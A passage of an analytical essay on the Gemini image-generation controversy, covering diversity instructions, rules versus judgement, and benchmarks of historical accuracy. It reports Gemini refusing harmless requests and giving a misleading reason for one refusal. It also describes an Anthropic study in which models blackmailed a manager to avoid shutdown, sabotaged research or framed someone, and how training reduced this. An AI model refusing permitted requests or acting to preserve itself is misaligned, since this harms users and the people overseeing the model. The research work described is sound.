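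The final clause is much milder. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that it drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause caps the contractor's share of the cost of removing the model at 25% of the order. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause took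 effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

The Pentagon kept closer to the order. In a memo dated 20 October 2026, the day after the GSA's clause took effect, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, called compliance with the order mandatory and supplied contract language that offices can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to written notice that a model's output may have violated the principles.

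## The view that the aim was right but its contexts were never worked out

Some AI ethics researchers thought Google was right to worry about image generators that draw only white people, but had never worked out who would use Gemini and for what. Google's political critics, by contrast, thought the company had cared too much about diversity.

### Mitchell's argument about foreseeable use

Margaret Mitchell made this case in a February 2024 essay for TIME. She had founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru. Mitchell writes that Google fired them both after they reported on the dangers of language models. According to a TIME profile of Mitchell, Google says that she broke its code of conduct and that Gebru resigned. Mitchell therefore had a personal stake in arguing that Google should listen to people like her.

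In Mitchell's method, before building a system, the team asks how people will use and misuse it. It charts which uses are most likely to do good and which are most likely to do harm. It then works through the likely errors for each use, especially those that affect groups who suffer discrimination. She thought Gemini's developers had instead taken a "one size fits all" approach.

With invented users, part of the exercise might look like this:

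| Who is asking | Request | What they need | What a rule to vary everyone produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| a designer making a brochure | students in a library | a range of people | a range of people |
| a teacher making a worksheet | the Founding Fathers | white men | a mixed group |
| a director planning a play with a mixed cast | the Founding Fathers on stage | a mixed group | a mixed group |
| someone hoping to embarrass Google | a Nazi soldier | nothing Google wants to supply | a picture worth posting |

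The teacher and the director are asking about the same historical people, so a list of historical figures isn't enough to determine what the system should draw. The system has to infer the user's purpose. Mitchell suggested that Gemini needed a component to identify whether someone wanted historical or diverse pictures and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious.

She credited the developers with foreseeing that a generator would draw too many white people in neutral or positive roles, and guessed that they had added a submodule "designed to show darker skin tones". By her account, they stopped there because a bias towards white people was an obvious public relations disaster for a company whose photo app had once labelled Black people as gorillas, while it was harder to imagine mistakes about context causing a scandal. This is close to Thompson's first theory, that Google was scared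 of criticism.

If Mitchell's guess about the submodule is right, it supports the critics more than she allows. A component that only made skin darker would change images of the Founding Fathers but not of a Zulu king, which is the one-sidedness the critics complained about.

Her argument also fits the refusals less well than the pictures. It doesn't take a subtle reading of context to see that a request for a white couple is harmless. Mowshowitz, who discussed a thread by Mitchell in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, reports that her preferred system would have drawn the couple, because asking for a particular type of person isn't harmful in itself. He found that system "eminently reasonable", but thought Google had deliberately trained Gemini to treat such requests as harmful. He argued that people who know how to do these things wisely can't help unless the company wants to do them wisely.

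### Would foresight have caught the soldier?

Mitchell's exercise would very probably have caught Gemini's racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. She gives "historical depictions" as an example of a foreseeable use, and a team that wrote that down and tried a few such requests would have seen the problem. The part of the exercise that covers misuse would probably have revealed it too, since trolls would be quick to request images of Nazis.

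Gemini refused one user's correctly spelled request for the soldier, which suggests that somebody at Google had thought to block Nazi pictures. If so, Google foresaw the misuse but did not consider what its diversity instruction would do to requests that got through.

In other failures, the developers didn't need to anticipate the context because the user stated it. Creative Collaboration's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows pictures that Gemini made for "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" among its examples of diversity that didn't fit the history. Even a team that hadn't thought of medieval kings could have built a system that followed a request for something "historically accurate".

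Critics reply to Mitchell that all this was obvious. Mowshowitz wrote that the result of adding a diversity request to every prompt was "very easy to predict", and Silver had already called Vikings the base case. An opinion columnist excerpted by OODA Loop observes that a human graphics editor knows without thinking to diversify images of doctors but not of Nazis, and adds that people take decades to acquire this judgement.

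The critics are right that nobody needs a degree in social science to foresee that Gemini might draw a Black Founding Father. Their objection is weaker against the second claim in Mitchell's essay, her guess that the people best at foreseeing how the product would be used lacked the power to change it. Solana's sources described warnings that were ignored, which would fit that guess. Expertise matters more for requests like "an American woman", where sensible people disagree about what four portraits should show.

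### Nobody can list every context

An image generator accepts any sentence, so no team can list every situation in which a varied group would be wrong. A list that covers popes, Vikings and German soldiers will miss the Fairchild founders. Mitchell's approach doesn't need a complete list, because her chart is meant to show the team what kinds of judgement the system must make. The system then has to make those judgements for requests nobody anticipated.

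Mowshowitz described one way to do it. The system keeps the user's request unmodified, asks the text model how often one would expect to see a given kind of person in those circumstances, and then decides what to vary. Friedrich and colleagues built a step much like this. Mowshowitz suspected that he and one engineer could get his version working in a day with about 99% accuracy, but thought 99.99% would be "incredibly hard" without a lot of extra computation.

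The gap between those figures is large at Google's scale. If users asked for a million pictures of people a day (an invented number), 99% accuracy would leave 10,000 wrong ones and 99.99% would leave 100. At 99%, someone looking for errors would have an even chance of finding one within about 69 requests, assuming errors were independent. Even that would have been a great improvement on February 2024, when reporters found errors within a handful of attempts.

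Other specialists doubted that Google could repair Gemini in the few weeks that Hassabis had promised. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the BBC that there was no easy fix because there was no single right answer about what the pictures should show. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, thought the problem was probably embedded both in the training data and in the algorithms on top of it. Good enough engineering might solve the problem Woodward described, but Luccioni's would remain even if Google could make Gemini draw whatever the company wanted.

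On the other side, VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship* reports that some users saw more historically accurate pictures while the complaints were still spreading, and took this as a sign that Google was correcting the system in real time. But Gemini's results varied so much that these users may just have been lucky. Fast Company Middle East argued instead that systems with random outputs are hard to fix and that users can get around guardrails unless a company blocks whole subjects. Google took six months to bring back images of people, which supports that argument.

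A general reminder about context doesn't seem to be enough. The prompt-rewriting instructions that users attributed to OpenAI's DALL·E included the sentence "Your choices should be grounded in reality". When Shaw, Ye and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, gave those instructions to the language model GPT-3.5, they got pictures much like Gemini's for various historical requests. They call the result anecdotal, and GPT-3.5 was an old model by then, but the sentence was evidently too weak to override the rest of the instructions, which required every person's descent and gender to be specified.

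### What "historically accurate" means in a picture

Luccioni's doubt matters most for requests about history, where critics often spoke as though accuracy alone determined the right picture. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he could understand Google's sensitivity about bias in "theoretical scenarios", but that many of the pictures were about "actual history". That distinction works well for the Founding Fathers but is less useful for a Viking, who is an imagined person in a real period.

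A picture of a Black resident of a Viking-age town can be accurate in the sense that such a person may have lived there. But a set of pictures also suggests how common such people were. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 100 residents was Black. If an artist picked four residents at random, the chance that two or more were Black would be about 1 in 1,700. A set of four portraits with two Black faces would therefore give a false idea of the town, even though each portrait was possible.

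The user's words can be ambiguous too. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* reproduces Gemini's response to a request for the King of England: a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. A user who wants the reigning king needs the picture of Charles, while one inventing a king for a novel could use the Asian man. Neither is likely to want the woman, because both asked for a king.

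GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history* argues that a generator has no access to accuracy in any of these senses, because it has learned what a Nazi uniform looks like but not who wore it. That fairly describes what goes wrong when an instruction changes who is shown wearing the uniform. It goes too far as a general claim, since the generator would probably have drawn a white man without that instruction. The same article reports that OpenAI's DALL·E refused to draw an American soldier of the Second World War, partly because the picture might glorify or trivialise a sensitive subject. Refusing such requests prevents inaccurate pictures but leaves the teacher with the worksheet no better off.

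Some writers on the ethics side doubted that Google's aim was as sound as Mitchell thought. Chris Gilliard, writing in The Atlantic and quoted in Mind Matters (2024), called Gemini's variety "synthetic inclusion" and said that neither the bot nor its data would ever "comprehensively mirror reality". That is true, but a generator can be closer to reality or further from it. His better point is that the variety reflects priorities set by product developers. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, asked in *Gemini AI controversy highlights AI racial bias challenge* whether companies should be the ones to decide what representation looks like.

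### Putting the disagreement in front of the user

Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, tried giving more of that decision to the user. They drew on agonistic pluralism, a theory developed by the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, which holds that conflict over meaning is a permanent part of democracy and that institutions should channel it instead of trying to end it. They built four versions of an image generator, all using the same underlying model:

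- **Baseline** drew the user's request as written.
- **Diverse** rewrote the request using the instructions attributed to DALL·E.
- **Reformulative** suggested more detailed versions of the request for the user to choose from.
- **Agonistic** offered competing interpretations of the request, each with a source from Wikipedia, and drew nothing more than a thumbnail until the user had accepted one.

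To find the interpretations, the agonistic version searched Wikipedia for pages related to the subject and ranked them by the average number of edits per editor. A high average suggests that the same people kept changing each other's work. A language model then wrote interpretations from the 20 highest-ranked pages, with instructions to challenge what an average person would picture.

Twenty-nine students at one American university each chose a subject, such as "Jesus", "a gun owner" or "World War II", and made a collage of ten pictures. They started with the baseline version, then improved the collage using the other three in varying orders. The students rated each version from 1 to 5, and the researchers coded their spoken reasons for adding each picture.

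| Version | Made me rethink my mental picture (1–5) | Gave me detailed control (1–5) | Pictures that widened the user's original idea | Pictures added for the sake of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.03 | 3.03 | 2% | 26% |
| Diverse | 1.48 | 2.59 | 5% | 24% |
| Reformulative | 1.93 | 3.79 | 6% | 38% |
| Agonistic | 2.97 | 3.90 | 19% | 45% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly higher percentages for the last two columns than its detailed results, which are the ones shown here.)

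The diverse version is the most relevant to Gemini. Participants felt less in control with it than with the plain generator, and they were no more likely to choose a picture because it showed an under-represented group. One said that its varied pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as though modern people had been "slapped into the wrong time period". Another worried that racially mixed soldiers of the Second World War would encourage "colorblind racism". People who share Google's aim should take this objection seriously, because a mixed group of Founding Fathers hides the fact that the real ones shut everyone else out.

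The study's design favours the agonistic version in some ways. Shaw and colleagues measured how far each version made people reflect, which is what they had designed the agonistic version to do. They also did the coding themselves, with moderate agreement between the two coders (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They did not measure whether the pictures were accurate. Someone who wants one picture for a worksheet may also not want to read a set of disputed interpretations first.

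They argue from these results that it is too simple to treat diversity and factuality as opposed. Their best example is a participant who was making a collage of the women's suffrage movement and hesitated to include women who weren't white, because many American suffrage leaders held racist views. The participant changed their mind after the agonistic version offered an interpretation about Black women who had led their own suffrage organisations. Adding those women made the collage more diverse and more accurate.

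This example shows that some conflicts between diversity and accuracy come from the user's incomplete knowledge of history. Not all of them do, since the American Declaration of Independence had no Black signatories. When a participant chose that subject, the agonistic version included non-white people by drawing on the Haitian Declaration of Independence. The participant was delighted and called their own approach "narrow-minded". The picture showed a different event, but it misled nobody because the source was available to read.

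Shaw and colleagues also cite *Hamilton*, the musical in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers, as evidence that inaccurate casting isn't always wrong. But here too the audience knows the casting is inaccurate, whereas Gemini's users asked for a picture and got one with no sign that Gemini had changed who it showed.

Leaving the choice to users also has a drawback. One participant, working on "an Arab person", was shown a picture of a Sudanese Arab and said they would like to include that identity, but left the picture out because they weren't familiar with Sudanese Arabs. A generator that always followed such choices would keep drawing the people its users already expected to see, which is the problem Google had set out to solve.

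## The view that the system followed its instructions too literally

Some commentators thought the argument about Google's politics distracted from the more serious problem that a leading AI company could not reliably make its own model do what the company intended. On their reading, Google had given Gemini a reasonable instruction and got results that nobody at the company wanted.

### Wong's and Mowshowitz's argument

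Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made this case in a popular thread. As *The Gemini Incident Continues* summarises it, he asked readers to set aside their views on "wokeness" and suppose that Google never meant to draw a diverse set of people in Nazi uniform. Wong argued that the problem would then be much bigger than it looks. Google could change instructions that reflected bad opinions, but if its instructions don't produce what it intends, it has a problem with every instruction it writes, including any meant to stop a far more capable system from doing serious harm.

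Mowshowitz agreed that the main lessons concern how people direct and control AI and "have nothing to do with the culture war." He thought that if Google had been better able to control Gemini, it would presumably have done something much more reasonable.

Many people replied to Wong that Google had done it on purpose. Mowshowitz assumed that Google had partly failed to foresee what the instruction would do and partly failed to foresee how people would react, and he found no mixture of the two comforting. Others said the problem was easy to fix. Mowshowitz agreed that Google could do vastly better, but answered that techniques for making AI behave as intended "only work if they work in practice", so a solution that a company could have used but didn't offers no protection.

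Mowshowitz's reply is sensible, but it shifts the question from whether companies can control their models, which was Wong's point, to whether they will take the trouble. The pictures are much better evidence for the second worry. Nobody has shown that Google wrote an exception for historical people, tested it and found that it failed, and a few requests for historical figures would have exposed the fault before launch.

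Wong's version also has some support. Albergotti (2024) wrote in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* that these models are so large and complex that it is extremely hard to control their outputs precisely. Google also took six months to bring back pictures of people.

This reading also explains some of the odder refusals better than the political one does. Stratechery reports that Gemini would not help someone sell a goldfish. Thompson listed this with its refusals over meat and fossil fuels, as part of the same slant, but it is hard to think of a political view at Google that would require it. It looks more like Gemini applied a rule about animals or sales too broadly and refused a harmless request.

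### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about what it means to apply a rule against its evident purpose. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a word has a core of settled meaning, where a judge can rely on the wording alone, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where the judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

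Lon Fuller replied the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule was surely not written to keep out memorials. Fuller concluded that readers rely on a rule's purpose even where its words seem clear. Banning the car looks easy only because any purpose the rule might have, such as quiet or the safety of children, would exclude cars.

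He added a second example, a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man is waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright but snoring. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down on a bench, but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Read literally, the rule applies to the passenger but not to the man with the pillow, which is the opposite of what it should do.

The German soldier of 1943 raises the same problem as Fuller's truck. An instruction to vary the people in pictures covers him as clearly as "vehicle" covers a truck. Because the meaning of "people" isn't in doubt, Hart's distinction between core and penumbra doesn't help with this case, but Fuller's appeal to purpose does.

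Suppose the memorial truck arrives at the gate and can't get in. Several things may have gone wrong, and each needs its own correction.

| What went wrong | At the park gate | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the wording | An automatic barrier stops every vehicle, and the council never programmed an exception for memorials | Add the exception |
| The reader misses the purpose | A new keeper has no idea why the rule exists and turns the truck away | Explain what the rule is for |
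| The reader sees the purpose but feels bound by the words | An experienced keeper knows the rule is about traffic, but believes that only the council can allow exceptions | Let the keeper depart from the wording |

In every row, the council's rule lacks an exception for memorials. The missing exception would do no harm if a sensible keeper felt free to use judgement. A gap in a rule fully explains the result only when nothing between the rule and the result takes account of the rule's purpose, which is why the first row has a barrier instead of a keeper.

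The council is responsible in each case, either for how it wrote the rule, for what it told the keeper, or for how much authority it gave him. This is relevant to Google's responsibility because the company both chose Gemini's instructions and trained the model that applied them.

### Which mistake Gemini made

#### The soldiers

The images of racially diverse soldiers best fit the explanation that the instructions' wording had a gap. Raghavan said that Google's tuning had failed to account for cases where a range of people was clearly wrong, which amounts to a rule missing an exception. The small rewriting model that Solana's sources described would probably apply such a rule literally, since it had only examples to follow and no statement of the rule's purpose.

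Mowshowitz similarly argued that Gemini's text model already had the "common sense" to know which people belong in which picture, and that Google had overridden it. One trick users found supports him. Gemini would sometimes draw a historical scene accurately if the user first pointed out that the situation had "lacked diversity", which suggests that the system had the knowledge but didn't use it by default.

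Other evidence suggests that Gemini treated the wording of its instructions as binding. In the Fairchild exchange, it got the number of founders right but still described them as a mixed group, and in later experiments a model noted the history correctly and altered it anyway. But the prompt that Google reportedly used may also explain the Fairchild answer. Mowshowitz passes on an observation by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, that the prompt, if genuine, misled Gemini about what the user had said, as well as misleading the user. A chatbot told that the user asked for diverse founders is not being too literal when it describes some.

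#### The white family

The refusals are much harder to explain as instructions followed too literally. Gemini drew a Black family and refused to draw a white one, but a ban on requests for specific ethnicities, read literally, would have ruled out both.

Within this scheme, the most likely explanation is that the model applied its instructions in a way that missed their purpose, treating the word "white" as a sign of racism. The refusals could also have come from the way requests were rewritten, as Platformer explained them, or from a preference among Gemini's makers, as the critics believed.

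Gemini's own explanations don't help to choose between these. According to Mowshowitz, it refused to draw a white drill rapper because the music had its roots in specific communities, but it drew a female drill rapper with a Glock pistol. He called the stated reason a lie, since Gemini would have refused the request whatever the origins of drill. Nobody can show that Gemini intended to deceive, but it clearly wasn't applying its stated reason as a rule.

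The view that Gemini was too literal is therefore weakest on the refusals, which also angered critics most. Wong's thread, as Mowshowitz reports it, relied on the examples of the Nazis and the Vikings.

#### Hitler and the memes

Gemini's answer about Hitler could mean that it missed the purpose of its guidance or that it treated the wording as binding. It stated the facts that settle the question and then applied what was probably a neutrality rule anyway. A person who wrote that reply would have seen the point and felt forbidden to say it, like the experienced keeper. But a language model can write that Hitler caused millions of deaths because such sentences usually follow his name, without considering whether those deaths make neutrality inappropriate.

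Mowshowitz asked Gemini for exceptions, apparently meaning moral questions that do have a clear answer, and its suggestions included helping someone in need and telling the truth. When he asked about each, Gemini more or less agreed that helping someone in need is right, but it called telling the truth a complex question, even though it had offered that as a clear case. Gemini seems able to state the limits of a rule without applying them, although two questions in one conversation are weak evidence.

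#### Where the comparison breaks down

Hart and Fuller were writing about people reading a text. The comparison works fairly well for a system prompt, which a chatbot reads each time it answers. In post-training, the model has no text to read, and the people who write the training examples interpret the guidance instead. If they read "be neutral" too literally, the model will learn their mistake. An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell whether the model misunderstood the rule or correctly learned a bad version of it, but Google could tell by comparing the guidance with the examples.

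### Giving the model the reasons

If the problem is that models apply rules without regard to their purpose, one remedy is to teach them the purpose. Anthropic took this approach in January 2026 when it rewrote the constitution for its chatbot Claude, a training document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes a move from a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways.

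Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says a company can guide a model by having it follow clear rules and decision procedures, or by cultivating good judgement and sound values that it applies in context. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when following them doesn't serve their goal. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, warns that rules can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations". Google's diversity instruction is a good example, although Anthropic doesn't mention it.

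The constitution also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader than the rule's author intended. Anthropic's example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. A model trained to follow this rule even when the advice doesn't help the user may learn that it is the kind of system that puts protecting itself before helping people, and act that way on other subjects. Something similar might explain why Gemini was evasive about so many subjects, though this is speculation because only Google has seen how it was trained. If Google trained it to be careful about race and elections in ways that put avoiding complaints before answering, it could have learned to avoid complaints in general.

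Here is how the difference might look for pictures, with two invented instructions. The bare rule is:

> Vary the race and sex of the people in pictures.

The explained version is:

> Image generators tend to draw the same kind of person for each role, which gives users a false idea of who fills those roles. Vary the people you draw where doing so would correct that idea. You may leave them unvaried where variety would mislead.

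With the second version, a system asked for German soldiers in 1943 can judge whether varying the people shown would correct a false idea or create one. It can do the same for the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, even if nobody at Google had thought of that request. The explanation addresses the risk that the system misses the rule's purpose. The last sentence permits departures from the rule, which addresses the risk that the system treats the wording as binding.

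Neither sentence helps if the component that adds the variety can't take reasons into account. A program that appends "from diverse ethnic groups" to every request will keep doing so regardless of the instructions written above it.

### Does teaching reasons work?

The most relevant experiment comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from behaving badly in fictional scenarios where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one scenario, an AI system learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

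The researchers first trained the model further on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved properly. Surprisingly, the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant again behaved properly in every example, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons for doing so. Training on these examples brought the rate down to about 3%.

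| Training examples | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Right action | 15% |
| Right action, with more discussion of the reasons | about 3% |

A third set of examples was less like the tests. The user, not the assistant, faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. These examples did as well as the best of the earlier ones with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Their success depended heavily on a last step, in which Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without that step, the rate went back up to 19%.

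The training that stuck closest to the tests reduced bad behaviour on those tests but not on a broader assessment. This is a good reason to be cautious about Brin's claim that Gemini was 80% better on the cases Google had covered.

These results suggest that a model learns less from examples of correct behaviour than its developers expect, and that it generalises better when it is also given the reasons for that behaviour. If Google trained a rewriter on examples alone, as Solana's sources said, this would help explain why the rewriter never learned which prompts it should not add variety to.

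But the experiment is far from showing that explaining the diversity instruction would have prevented Gemini's failures. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without reasons, rather than a rule with and without an explanation. The extra instructions also told the assistant to be transparent and strongly opposed to deception, so the better examples may have differed in firmness as well as in reasoning.

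More importantly, these tests measured blackmail and sabotage, which show too little regard for a rule, whereas Gemini applied a rule too widely. Learning why blackmail is wrong might help a model recognise when a rule doesn't apply, but the tests didn't measure that.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is closer to teaching explained principles, but they compared it with a model that lacked this training, not with one that had learned the same principles as bare rules. Kutasov and colleagues also note that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models in Anthropic's own training system and don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version, calls the advantage of teaching principles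 an "impression", which seems about right.

### What rules do better

Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate.

The invented instructions above show why checking for violations can be hard. A tester can audit the bare rule by asking for 100 pictures of groups and counting how many are mixed. For the explained version, the tester has to decide whether variety would have misled anyone in each picture. Two careful testers would agree about German soldiers but might well disagree about Vikings. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models so that the principles they report match how they respond, notes more generally that jurors may reach different verdicts on a vague rule such as "I aim to be a good and respectful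 model" but should reach similar ones on a precise rule.

Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says the constitution relies mostly on broad standards and argues that this choice affects much more than drafting style. For example, a standard gives more power to whoever applies it. Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that someone who follows a rule only when it serves its purpose is pursuing the purpose, not following the rule. The rule then no longer protects anyone from that person's mistakes. The keeper who waits for the council's permission looks foolish over the war memorial, but waiting may be the right choice if his judgement about trucks is bad.

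A system that uses judgement can also be persuaded. Users got round some of Gemini's refusals by negotiating with it, which was welcome when they wanted accurate pictures of medieval kings. The same openness would help someone who wanted racist pictures and could convincingly claim they were for a history lesson.

Mowshowitz described a further difficulty that particularly affects neutrality. If a chatbot always said that comparing people isn't its role and offered only considerations, however silly the question, it would be irritating, but nobody could infer a view from its refusals. Once it answers one comparison because the answer is obvious, people can read a view into its refusal to answer the next. If it says that Hitler was worse than a man who posts memes and then declines to rank two living politicians, the supporters of one of them will conclude that it thinks the two are close.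 He still thought refusing to judge was a bad policy, since declining to answer is itself an answer, but he doubted that the general case had an easy solution.

The best guide to choosing between firm rules and judgement seems to be how serious an error would be. Anthropic keeps a short list of "hard constraints", things Claude must never do whatever the argument, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgement may not be good enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Mowshowitz argued similarly that a system that judges context correctly 99% of the time is good enough for deciding who should appear in a Viking ship, but not for preventing sexual images of children. He thought companies could prevent those images almost completely, but only by also blocking many harmless pictures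 that come near the boundary.

By that standard, deciding when to vary people in pictures calls for judgement. A mistake embarrasses the company and misleads the user, who can usually see it and ask again. Google instead replaced one rigid rule with another. On 22 February it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people. The pause was predictable and easy to audit, and users could not persuade Gemini to make exceptions, but it also blocked harmless requests, such as a picture of someone walking a dog.

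## Does showing a range of people have to cost historical accuracy?

If variety and accuracy conflict, a company that wants images of varied firefighters has to accept some historically inaccurate images of soldiers. But if Google only specified its instruction badly, the same system should get both right with a better one. Researchers have tested this since 2024, though none could test Gemini as it was that February.

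### What a fixed diversity prompt costs

The most direct test is DoFaiR, which Wan and colleagues built to measure demographic factuality. This means how closely the race and sex of the people in a picture match those of the people who took part in the real event. DoFaiR has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each lists a historical event, a kind of participant and the groups who were there. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events, the researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages about who took part, and GPT-4o labelled the groups from those passages. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

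Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to show the faces of the participants in each event. They then repeated the requests with each of two fixed additions, the "diverse groups" wording and the "any race" wording. The cases about sex had matching versions. The FairFace classifier sorted every face into one of seven racial groups.

Two of their scores matter most here. Take a picture of the men who signed the American Declaration of Independence, all of them white, and suppose that its faces fall into four groups: white, Black, East Asian and Indian. The accuracy score counts how many of the seven groups are rightly present or rightly absent. White people are rightly present, and Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino people are rightly absent, so:

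accuracy = (1 + 3) / 7 = 4/7, or about 57%

The divergence score takes the number of groups in the picture, subtracts the number who were really there, and divides by seven:

divergence = (4 − 1) / 7 = 3/7, or about 43%

A divergence of zero is best. Both scores are flawed because they count groups and ignore how many faces belong to each. A picture in which every signer was Black would have an accuracy of 5/7 and a divergence of zero, both better than the mixed picture's scores, even though no one in it could have been there.

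Wan and colleagues report that the additions reduced accuracy by 11.03% on average. This appears to be a proportional fall for DALL·E 3. Its accuracy on race dropped by just over eight percentage points, from 64.9% to 56.6% with one addition and 56.4% with the other. Stable Diffusion 2 lost between three and five points.

They also report that divergence rose by 181.66%, but this figure is much less informative. It matches the average of four comparisons for DALL·E 3, two of which are about sex, where the starting divergence was so low (5.22%) that even a small rise is large in percentage terms. One of those two is also suspect because the published results on sex for the "diverse groups" wording are identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 on all four measures, which may be a copying error. In the race comparisons, which are more reliable, divergence rose by about 50% with one wording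 and 63% with the other.

The additions made the pictures more racially varied in 54.7% of the race cases, and 63.8% of those also became less accurate. So about 35% of all the race cases became more varied but less accurate, while roughly 20% became more varied without losing accuracy. This last result can occur when the added people were at the event but were missing from the picture made from the plain request.

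DALL·E 3 was also wrong about a third of the time when nothing was added to the request, though some of those errors were probably the classifier's. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checked the classifier, FairFace, on about a hundred generated pictures and found that it mislabelled race in nearly 20% of cases. At that rate, an accurate picture of ten white faces would have an 89% chance of appearing to include someone of another race (1 − 0.8^10). The comparison between requests with and without the additions is more trustworthy than the scores, since the same classifier labelled both.

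Wan and colleagues couldn't test Gemini because Google had already stopped it from drawing people. Their fixed wording is also cruder than the rewriting model that Solana's sources described. They measured how much historical accuracy is lost when a diversity request is added to every prompt about history, whatever its subject.

### Telling the system what happened

Wan and colleagues then tried three ways of reducing this loss of historical accuracy with DALL·E 3, keeping the diversity wording in each. In the simplest, a language model thought step by step about the request before DALL·E 3 drew it. In the second, the language model first wrote down what it knew about the participants' race or sex. In the third, it received Wikipedia passages about the participants and turned them into instructions for the picture.

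| What DALL·E 3 worked from (race cases) | Accuracy, "diverse groups" wording | Accuracy, "any race" wording | Divergence, "diverse groups" wording | Divergence, "any race" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diversity wording only | 56.6% | 56.4% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| plus step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| plus facts the model recalled | 66.1% | 60.9% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |

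Without any diversity wording, the accuracy was 64.9% and the divergence 19.0%.

Reasoning brought the race scores back to about where they had started, but it was unreliable. In the cases about sex, with the "any sex" wording, it raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 71.8%, still below the 78.4% for the plain request. Wan and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning could correctly state that only men took part in an event, and then plan how to change that. The model had been instructed to diversify, but not told whether that instruction or historical accuracy took priority.

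When facts from Wikipedia were added, requests for diversity produced more accurate pictures than requests with no diversity wording. This is strong evidence against a fixed conflict between diversity and accuracy. But the method had an advantage that it wouldn't have in ordinary use, because Wan and colleagues wrote the answer key from Wikipedia passages and retrieved the added facts with the same kinds of search. A user asking about an obscure guild, or about an event whose Wikipedia article doesn't mention race, would get less help.

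DoFaiR also can't show whether the remedy keeps variety where people want it. Every case in it is a historical event, so a system that ignored the diversity wording would score well. A proper test has to include requests with no historical setting, like the firefighter, as well as historical ones, like the soldier.

### Testing for both mistakes at once

DivBench, which Friedrich and colleagues published in 2025, tests image generators for both too little and too much diversity. It has only 60 prompts, and the researchers generated 100 pictures for each. Twenty prompts leave race and sex open ("farmer", "detective"), 20 fix the sex ("pope", "nun"), and 20 fix the race ("samurai", "Maasai person"). A system under-diversifies if it draws the same kind of farmer every time, and over-diversifies if it draws female popes.

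Two scores distinguish these mistakes. Precision is the share of the groups shown in the pictures that belong there, and recall is the share of the groups that belong there that are shown. Pictures of popes that include both men and women have a precision of 1/2, because only men belong, and a recall of 1. Pictures of farmers that show only men have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, because women are missing.

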